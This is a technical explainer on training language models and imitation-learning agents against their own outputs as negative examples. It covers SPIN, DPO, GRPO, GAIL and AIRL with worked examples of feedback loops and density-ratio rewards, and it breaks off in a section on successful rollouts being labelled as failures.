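# Using a model's own outputs as negative examples, and the feedback loops this creates

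## What it means to train a model against its own outputs

Contrastive training improves a model by raising the probability of some outputs and lowering the probability of others, called negative examples. People or a different model can write the negative examples, but many methods take them from the model being trained. The model answers a prompt, and its answer is used as an example of what to avoid. Each update changes the model, which changes the negative examples available for the next update.

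*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that trains a language model against its own previous version, and includes an example from one round. The prompt is a question about the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The answer in the training data opens with a disclaimer about current figures, then names buses as the historical favourite and mentions trains and taxis. The model's own answer gives much more precise figures, which are probably invented: 55% of commuters use cars, 23% public transport and 12% bikes, and 10% walk. Training on 50,000 pairs of this kind raises the probability of the data's answers relative to the model's. The new model's reply to the Southampton question also has a disclaimer, followed by a description of buses, trains, ferries and cycling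 with no percentages. The next round uses this reply as the negative example, so training lowers its probability relative to the data's answer, even though it is better than the previous reply.

The favoured answers are meant to stand for human writing, though in this case they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Their source makes little difference to the mechanics, which depend on the training loop being unable to alter these answers.

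### Policies, rollouts and the reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. An output sampled from the policy is called a rollout. A chatbot's rollout is usually a single response, while a robot's is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is taken.

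Negatives are fresh if the current policy produced them and stored if they are left over from an earlier version. From the second round onwards, Chen and colleagues mixed the two, adding 50,000 answers from the previous round to 50,000 new ones. Strictly speaking, a rollout stops being fresh at the next parameter update, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who train models on preferences also use "on-policy" more loosely, for text from the checkpoint that training started from.

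A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because this product can get very small, training uses its logarithm, which is a sum over tokens and easier to handle. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003 and a log-probability of about −10.5. "Pushing a response down" means lowering its log-probability.

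To compare two policies, researchers mostly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $P$, of how much more probable $P$ makes them than $Q$ does, on a log scale. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value also depends on the direction. From a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to a fair coin, it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51.

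The KL divergence appears in the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, learns from human comparisons to score responses, and the policy then learns to produce responses with high scores:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right)$$

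Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's rollouts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can shrink to a few high-scoring answers.

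### From comparisons to a training signal

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give either one a mark. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

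The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula.

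Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved that relation for the reward and got $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The result is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that contains nothing except probabilities the models can compute:

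$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

The average is over a dataset of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a positive answer $y^+$ and a negative answer $y^-$. Each fraction measures how much training has changed an answer's probability relative to the reference policy, and $\beta$ scales that change to give a reward.

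At the start the policy equals the reference, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of $y^+$ by 2 and lowers that of $y^-$ by 3, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Each step raises the log-probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$ with a weight equal to the probability of the wrong ordering under the implied rewards. In this example, that weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

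The formula does not depend on the source of $y^-$. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the starting model generates both answers, people choose between them, and the pairs then stay fixed. The model trains on its own outputs, but there is no feedback loop unless someone samples new pairs from the updated model and repeats the procedure.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples many answers to each question from the policy (64 in that work) and scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

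### Three ways for an output to become a negative

The Southampton answer became a negative because the model wrote it. Nobody checked whether it was worse than the expert's. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) uses the same rule: it trains an agent on expert demonstrations with the help of a classifier that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Labelling by source is easy because it needs only a set of demonstrations, but the labels don't reflect quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out that for a sizeable share of prompts the reference answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse. Training then lowers the probability of a good rollout merely because the policy produced it. Such rollouts are false negatives, and we should expect more of them as the policy improves.

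Labelling by grade requires a judge, which can be a person, a reward model, another language model or a program that checks answers. The policy writes several responses, the judge ranks them, and the lower-ranked ones become negatives. The positives now come from the policy too. Li and colleagues put two methods in this category, separate from those that imitate demonstrations: iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on newly sampled and ranked pairs, and self-play preference optimization (SPPO). GRPO also belongs here, and it grades each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question. If 48 of 64 answers to a maths question are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 64 are right, there are no negatives and the policy learns nothing from that question. When the judge is a learned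 model, errors in its ranking become errors in the labels.

An output can also become a negative example when the model revises it. The model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a new version. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, bases the criticism on a written list of principles. Training can then pair the two versions, with the draft as the rejected one, or imitate the revision and leave the draft out. Both approaches assume that the revision is better, even though the model has to find its own mistakes.

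### Why use the model's own outputs

A model's own outputs contain the errors it actually makes. This matters most in long answers, where the model builds on what it has already written. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it has to continue from that mistake, and a fixed collection of other people's proofs may contain no such situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey from 2026, warns that training on fixed preference pairs can improve the ranking of the curated answers while leaving errors of this kind largely uncorrected. Using the model's own outputs also means that developers do not have to collect bad examples separately, though sampling takes computing time and labelling by grade still requires a judge.

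Experiments mostly support training a model against its own outputs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that sampling from the current policy generally improves performance and efficiency, especially when the best answers are far from what the reference policy tends to write. It also found that DPO, which pushes down the probability of rejected answers, improved much more on the reference policy than methods without this downward push. But in a simplified test where the best answers were already likely under the reference policy and the data covered them, the two kinds of method did about equally well. *DeepSeekMath* reported a related result for fine-tuning on correct answers alone. Early in training, answers from the current policy worked about as well as answers from the starting model, but they worked clearly better later, when the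 two models wrote noticeably different answers.

In some preference data, though, neither response comes from the model being trained. Lambert describes two openly released models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preference data pairs chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. According to Delta Learning, the theory behind this method, the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

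The choice of negative examples can matter a good deal. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) kept two correct solutions per maths problem and added incorrect ones. Near-correct negatives raised average accuracy by 2.02 points and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 3.92 points. Clearly invalid negatives lowered these measures by 0.52 and 4.03 points. Because the solutions were stored, the experiment helps show which mistakes are worth training against, but not whether the policy itself should supply them. Still, it gives some reason to prefer a competent model's own near misses to arbitrary bad text.

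### Ancestors

Training a model against its own samples predates large language models. Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence (2002) trained a model to give higher probability to real data and lower probability to samples the model produced in a few steps starting from that data. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, learns a distribution by training a model to tell real data from samples of a chosen noise distribution. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier's odds that a sample is real equal the density ratio, which is the sample's probability under the data divided by its probability under the noise. In generative adversarial networks (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the fixed noise with the outputs of a second network, the generator, which trains to raise the score that the classifier, or discriminator,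 gives those outputs. Newer methods for language models draw directly on this work. Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to a generative adversarial network in which successive versions of one language model serve as both generator and discriminator, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, returned to noise-contrastive estimation with the previous version's answers as the noise.

### What moves during training

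As such a loop runs, the negatives can change, and so can the standard that decides what counts as good. In DPO on a stored dataset, neither changes. In the Southampton example, the negatives change every round while the reference answers stay the same. SPIN also resets the reference policy to the latest model each round, so the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. GRPO with a program that checks final answers also has changing negatives and a fixed standard, but its grades are relative to the group average, so the line between positive and negative can shift even when the scorer does not change. If the scorer gives partial credit, an answer that scores 0.6 is a positive in a group that averages 0.4 but a negative once the group average rises to 0.8.

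*DeepSeekMath* also tried an iterative version of GRPO in which both the negatives and the standard used to judge them change, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a policy that has changed. At each iteration, the reward model trained further on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in, and the reference policy was reset to the current policy. The policy's outputs therefore influenced the scores that later outputs received. A rule outside the loop still constrained it by labelling the reward model's training data according to whether answers were correct. An anchor is an element that the loop cannot change, such as this rule, a set of human demonstrations or a frozen judge.

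## How a classifier of expert and agent behaviour becomes a reward

Demonstrations provide a fixed reference for training, but they don't include scores. They record what an expert did, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for anything the policy might do, including things no expert would try. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Adversarial methods such as GAIL train a discriminator to distinguish expert behaviour from the policy's and use its output as the reward. The policy's rollouts are therefore always negative examples, and the reward changes as the policy changes.

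Researchers developed these methods mostly for robots and simulated bodies, where a rollout is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states (the situations the agent is in) and actions (what it does there). The environment's dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows an action. A language model answering a prompt is the simple case, with one state (the prompt) and one action (the whole response).

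### Where the negatives come from

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, fuel and other costs, and tried to infer the weights from GPS records. The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, including the ones the drivers took. Ziebart and colleagues therefore treated the demonstrations as samples from a distribution in which a trajectory $\tau$ becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises:

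$$P_\phi(\tau) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(\tau)}}{Z_\phi}, \qquad Z_\phi = \sum_{\tau'} e^{r_\phi(\tau')}$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward function with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $Z_\phi$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Among all distributions that match the demonstrations on average in chosen features, such as miles of motorway, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out. The model also allows for imperfect experts, because a slightly worse route is only slightly less likely. This form applies to environments without randomness. In environments with randomness, each trajectory's probability is also multiplied by a factor for the chance events along the way, and this factor does not depend on $\phi$.

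Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the demonstrations probable. The log-probability of a demonstration is $r_\phi(\tau) - \log Z_\phi$, and the gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is

$$\nabla_\phi \log Z_\phi = \frac{1}{Z_\phi}\sum_{\tau} e^{r_\phi(\tau)}\, \nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\phi(\tau)\, \nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)$$

which is an average over trajectories drawn from the model itself. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the full gradient:

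$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\phi}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\right]$$

Each step raises the reward of the expert's behaviour and lowers the reward of the behaviour the model predicts for an agent with this reward. The decrease comes from $Z_\phi$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, so the demonstrations can gain probability only if other trajectories lose it.

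Suppose there are three routes, each with its own adjustable reward, and the expert always takes the first. If all three rewards start at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third. The gradient is +0.67 for the first route and −0.33 for each of the others. If the third route's probability later falls to 0.01, its gradient is only −0.01. Training therefore lowers the reward most for wrong routes to which the model still assigns a high probability, which is a good reason to draw negatives from the learner instead of inventing bad routes at random.

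In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues calculated the model's average directly, without needing an agent to drive any routes. They worked backwards from the destination on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. Their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

That calculation needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states. For a robot arm or a language model, we have to sample instead. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm called guided cost learning, which trains a policy to collect the current reward while keeping its entropy high. A policy that does this perfectly produces each trajectory with probability proportional to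 $e^{r_\phi}$, which is the distribution in the negative part of the gradient. Its rollouts can therefore serve as negatives in place of samples from $P_\phi$. If the policy hasn't been fully trained on the current reward, its rollouts come from the wrong distribution. Guided cost learning corrects for this by weighting each rollout, but the weights become very noisy when the policy misses trajectories with high reward.

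Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) derived the same gradient in *Escaping the Verifier* for language models that reason before they answer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, $P_\phi$ becomes the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the gradient gains a factor of $1/\beta$. They then used the usual shortcut of replacing the ideal policy for the current reward with the current policy in training, so the negatives come only approximately from $P_\phi$.

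The derivation does not label any rollout as bad. If the expert and the policy produce a trajectory equally often, the upward and downward pushes on its reward cancel. Using a good rollout as a negative example does harm only when these pushes don't cancel, for example because the few available demonstrations happen not to include it.

### GAIL step by step

Older forms of inverse reinforcement learning are slow because they train a policy almost to completion after every change to the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward if the aim is to copy behaviour. They proved that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to finding a policy that visits each state-action pair about as often as the expert does.

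The penalty placed on the reward function during the inference determines how closely the visits must match. With no penalty the match must be exact, which is useless with a few recordings because the policy would have to avoid every pair that the recordings happen to lack. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty for which the mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. A classifier can estimate this divergence from samples alone, because the divergence is larger when the best possible classifier can separate the two sources more reliably.

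Papers differ on what the classifier's output means. From here on, $D$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to an example having come from the expert, and the policy maximises a reward. Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the example came from the policy, and minimise a cost of $\log D$. Translated, their cost becomes a reward of $-\log(1-D)$. GAIL then repeats four steps:

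1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises $D$ for the expert's state-action pairs and lowers it for the pairs just recorded.
3. Score each recorded pair with $-\log(1-D)$. A pair with $D = 0.9$ earns 2.30, one with $D = 0.5$ earns 0.69 and one with $D = 0.1$ earns 0.11.
4. Update the policy to collect more of this reward, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

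The negatives are always fresh, because each round uses only the latest trajectories. The expert's recordings never change.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. They compared it mainly with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. A single mistake can take a cloned policy into a state that the demonstrations do not cover. On the humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tried. Cloning did better on Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

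Training the policy against its own rollouts reduced the number of demonstrations GAIL needed, but the policy still had to produce those rollouts. This took roughly as many interactions with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

### The best score is a density ratio

Suppose that the expert produces an output $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and that the source of negatives produces it with probability $q(y)$. The discriminator sees equal numbers of examples from each. Its average loss on $y$ is

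$$-p(y)\log D(y) - q(y)\log\big(1 - D(y)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, so the best discriminator is

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The log-odds of the best discriminator are therefore the log of the density ratio $p/q$, as in noise-contrastive estimation. If the two sources supply unequal numbers of examples, the log-odds shift by a constant. GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D^*)$ equals $\log(1 + p/q)$, which also depends only on this ratio.

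Some discriminators compare two outputs instead of classifying one. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove a matching result for a discriminator that learns, through the Bradley-Terry model, to score a teacher's response above a student's response to the same prompt. Take two responses $i$ and $j$. The teacher wrote $i$ and the student $j$ in a share $p_i q_j$ of comparisons, and the reverse happened in a share $p_j q_i$. Bradley-Terry fits these frequencies best when the odds of preferring $i$ are $p_i q_j / p_j q_i$, so the gap between the scores is

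$$r_i - r_j = \log\frac{p_i q_j}{p_j q_i} = \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The score $r(y) = \log\big(p(y)/q(y)\big) + c$ satisfies this for every pair at once. The constant $c$ can differ between prompts, but it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, all with non-zero probability under both sources, and a discriminator flexible enough to give each response any score.

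The reward therefore depends on the source of the negatives as much as on the expert. Suppose the expert gives a response 10% of the time and $c$ is zero. If the policy gives that response 1% of the time, its reward is $\log 10$, or 2.3. At 10% the reward is 0, and at 50% it is −1.6. The reward measures how much less often the policy gives the response than the expert does, so it works as a training signal but is a poor measure of quality.

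### One loop in numbers

Ma and colleagues illustrate the ratio with two kinds of response, A and B. The expert gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the policy does the opposite. The reward gap between them is

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

in favour of A. What happens next depends on how far the policy moves. Li and colleagues take the previous round's policy as the reference policy, so the solution of the KL-penalised objective is

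$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, e^{r_k(y)/\beta}$$

Putting the two results together shows how the loop behaves. Let $\ell_k$ be the policy's log-odds of giving A in round $k$, and let $\ell_E = \log 4$, about 1.39, be the expert's. The reward gap is $\ell_E - \ell_k$, and the update adds this gap divided by $\beta$ to the policy's log-odds. The remaining error is therefore

$$\ell_E - \ell_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)\left(\ell_E - \ell_k\right)$$

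The table gives the policy's probability of A after each round, where the expert's is 0.80.

| $\beta$ | Error multiplied by | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.985 | 0.20 | 0.985 | 0.20 |

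With $\beta = 1$ the policy reaches the expert in one round, and with $\beta = 2$ the error halves each round. With $\beta = 0.75$ the policy overshoots, but the swings die out. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability of A keeps alternating between 0.20 and 0.985. Below 0.5 each swing is larger than the last. At $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the probability of A goes from 0.20 to 0.996 and then to 0.008.

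The oscillation occurs even though this calculation assumes a perfect discriminator, retrained to its optimum every round, with unlimited samples and an exact policy update. The score correctly measures the gap between expert and policy when the discriminator is trained, but a large step moves the policy so far that the measurement no longer holds. After the overshoot, the policy overuses response A, and A's reward turns negative.

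The calculation simplifies real training, in which GAIL's discriminator takes a single gradient step per round and never reaches its optimum, and a neural network's update for one prompt affects its answers to others. Still, it adds a reason for small policy steps. Ho and Ermon justified TRPO by the noise in policy gradient estimates, but in this calculation the policy overshoots even without noise.

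Ma and colleagues use the same example to show the effect of stored negatives. Suppose half the negatives come from earlier policies that gave A and B equally often. The negatives as a whole are then 35% A and 65% B, and the reward gap falls from 2.77 to 2.01, which makes the step gentler. But stored negatives also change where the loop settles. If the stored half stayed at 50% A, even a policy that always gave A would only bring the negatives to 75% A, still below the expert's 80%. The reward would therefore keep favouring A, and the policy would stop giving B entirely. Ma and colleagues avoid this by continually replacing old comparisons with recent ones, so that the stored negatives follow the policy with a delay.

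### When the policy matches the expert

Once the policy matches the expert, $p = q$ for every output and the best discriminator always returns one half. GAIL's reward is then $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every state and action, and the log-odds are zero. Equal rewards don't push the policy to change, which is right for a method meant to imitate the expert. Cai and colleagues use a language model that outputs a label as their discriminator. They argue that it can only guess at this point, so the policy gets random rewards instead of equal ones.

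If someone froze this discriminator and used it to train a new agent from scratch, the agent would earn the same reward whatever it did. Ho and Ermon wanted only the policy. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that they deliberately bypassed recovering a reward and did not analyse the one their method learned. A reusable reward is useful when circumstances change. For example, a policy that copies how a four-legged robot runs is of little use after two of the legs fail, but a reward for moving forwards would still apply.

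Finn and colleagues found a way to keep the information about the expert. If the policy's probability $\pi$ for an output is available, there is no need to learn it. They built it into the discriminator:

$$D_\phi(y) = \frac{e^{f_\phi(y)}}{e^{f_\phi(y)} + \pi(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D_\phi(y)}{1 - D_\phi(y)} = f_\phi(y) - \log \pi(y)$$

Only $f_\phi$ is learned. The best log-odds are $\log p - \log \pi$, so the best $f_\phi$ is $\log p$, which does not depend on the policy. In the two-response example, the gap in $f_\phi$ between A and B is 1.39 in every round. The gap in $-\log\pi$ is +1.39 at the start, for a total of 2.77, and −1.39 when the policy matches the expert, for a total of zero. At that point the discriminator no longer distinguishes expert responses from the policy's, but $f_\phi$ is still 1.39 higher for A than for B.

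Finn and colleagues proved that, with this discriminator, generative adversarial training optimises the same objective as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The policy's reward becomes $f_\phi - \log\pi$. To maximise its average reward, the policy has to reach high $f_\phi$ while keeping its entropy high, which is the same task as the sampler's in guided cost learning.

When $\pi$ is available, one could train the policy to make the demonstrations probable, without using a discriminator. Finn and colleagues argue that this approach, maximum likelihood, fails differently from adversarial training when the model is too small to represent everything the expert does. Maximum likelihood spreads the policy over all the demonstrations and so gives probability to outputs no expert would produce. Adversarial training tends to concentrate the policy on part of what the expert does, so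 the outputs look more realistic but vary less.

### AIRL and rewards that transfer

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this discriminator into a working algorithm, AIRL. It uses the same loop as GAIL, but with a different form of discriminator and a different reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$. (The background part of their paper prints this reward with the opposite sign, but their algorithm and proofs use the version given here.) They also made the discriminator classify single steps instead of whole trajectories, because the trajectory version easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal. On Half-Cheetah, a task with a running two-legged figure, the trajectory version scored −670.7, compared with 1839.8 for AIRL.

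Working step by step makes $f$ less independent of the policy, because the discriminator now takes states as well as actions as input, and the policy determines which states appear among the negatives. Combining the discriminator's form with the density-ratio result gives a best $f$ of $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, plus the log of how often the expert visits state $s$ divided by how often the policy does. This second term is zero only when the two visit $s$ equally often.

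Even at that point, $f$ is a flawed reward because it equals the expert's advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's average prospects in that state. The advantage depends on where actions lead, so it combines the expert's goal with the dynamics of the environment where the demonstrations took place. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled. In their example, action $a$ leads from a start state S to state A, action $b$ leads from S to state B, and the agent returns to S from either. The true reward favours visiting A and penalises visiting B. A reward of +1 for taking action $a$ and −1 for taking action $b$ produces the same behaviour, so the two rewards can't be told apart from the demonstrations. If the dynamics are then swapped so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ to A, an agent with the true reward switches to $b$, but an agent with the action reward keeps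 choosing $a$ and visits B for ever.

To separate goal from dynamics, AIRL splits $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s, a, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function $g$ is the reward to keep. The function $h$ is there to absorb what depends on the dynamics, because adding a term of the form $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to a reward never changes which policy is best in the original environment. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, and $h$ the long-run value of each state up to a constant, under these conditions:

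- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The states are connected in a particular way. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must join all the states.
- Training reaches the best possible $f$.

Their experiments largely support the idea. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When the dynamics changed, an agent trained on that reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, while an agent trained on a reward that also depended on actions did little better than chance. In a maze where the gap in a wall moved from the left side to the right, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently found the goal. Agents trained on rewards that depended on actions went back to the blocked path.

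The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant". Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of a healthy ant, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned round and crawled forwards on its back legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while an ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The researchers describe behaviour under their transferred rewards as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the small environments much better than this result.

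GAIL's policy scored −58.8 on the same test, but the comparison is uneven. GAIL doesn't produce a reward to retrain on, so its policy had to control the damaged ant without retraining, while AIRL's agent could retrain with the new body. The comparison with action-dependent rewards in the maze is fairer, because those agents retrained too, and it supports the same conclusion about state-only rewards.

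Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On ordinary imitation tasks with 50 demonstrations, unrestricted AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, but state-only AIRL scored 891.9 on Half-Cheetah, half the unrestricted version's score. Some goals, such as saving energy, depend on actions. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried to preserve transfer without the restriction. Its reward depends on both state and action, and the function it uses in the role of $h$ also regularises the policy's updates. *oIRL* (2020) still described learned rewards as generally heavily entangled with the dynamics and credited adversarial methods with only some success.

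The transfer result does not carry over easily to language models. Li and colleagues treat a response as a single choice with no meaningful dynamics, so a state-only reward would depend only on the prompt and give every response to it the same score. Treating each token as an action doesn't help either. Every partial text has exactly one predecessor, so only texts that differ in just their last token are linked, and the condition on connected states fails.

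### What the recovered score measures

For a single choice, AIRL's discriminator can at best recover $f = \log p$, the logarithm of how often the expert produces an output. Suppose that, when asked for a proof, mathematicians give a routine argument 95% of the time and a shorter, more elegant one 5% of the time. The routine proof then scores higher by $\log 19$, about 2.9. Reading this gap as a difference in quality requires assuming, as Ziebart and colleagues did, that experts choose outputs with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. That is plausible for taxi routes, since drivers mostly avoid inefficient ones, but less plausible where good outputs are rare because they are hard to find.

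The recovered score can also be wrong about behaviour that the policy no longer shows. Fu and colleagues observed that a learned reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard for a new agent to learn from. The density ratio suggests why. Once the policy has abandoned a mistake, the mistake appears neither in the demonstrations nor among the fresh negatives, so $p$ and $q$ are both close to zero and no data determine the score. The discriminator may have given the mistake a low score earlier, but further training can raise that score without increasing the loss. To limit the problem, Fu and colleagues included rollouts from the previous 20 iterations among the negatives, which they describe as only a partial remedy. A new agent starts out making many of those early mistakes, so it depends on the reward for behaviour on which the discriminator has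 the least data.

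## When successful rollouts are labelled as failures

An adversarial discriminator has too little data on mistakes the policy has abandoned, and it also learns to penalise behaviour the policy has mastered. Early in training almost every rollout fails, so labelling them all as negatives mostly matches their quality. As the policy improves, more of its rollouts do the task as well as the demonstrations, but the discriminator still trains to give them low scores. Because the demonstrations are limited, it can do this by finding differences between the two sources that are unrelated to task performance.

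Whether it is a mistake to label a successful rollout as a failure depends on the aim. If the policy should copy the expert in every respect, any difference is worth penalising. But Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that people who use imitation learning mostly want the task done, in which case a successful rollout with a negative label is mislabelled.

### A small case

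Suppose that the demonstrations always succeed and that the policy succeeds with frequency $s$. The discriminator trains on equal amounts of both, and can observe only whether the task was done. The density-ratio result then gives

$$D(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+s}, \qquad D(\text{failure}) = 0$$

GAIL's reward for a success, $-\log(1-D)$, falls from 2.40 at $s = 0.1$ to 1.10 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.69 at $s = 1$, while the reward for a failure stays at 0. The signal weakens as $s$ increases, but a success always gets a higher reward than a failure.

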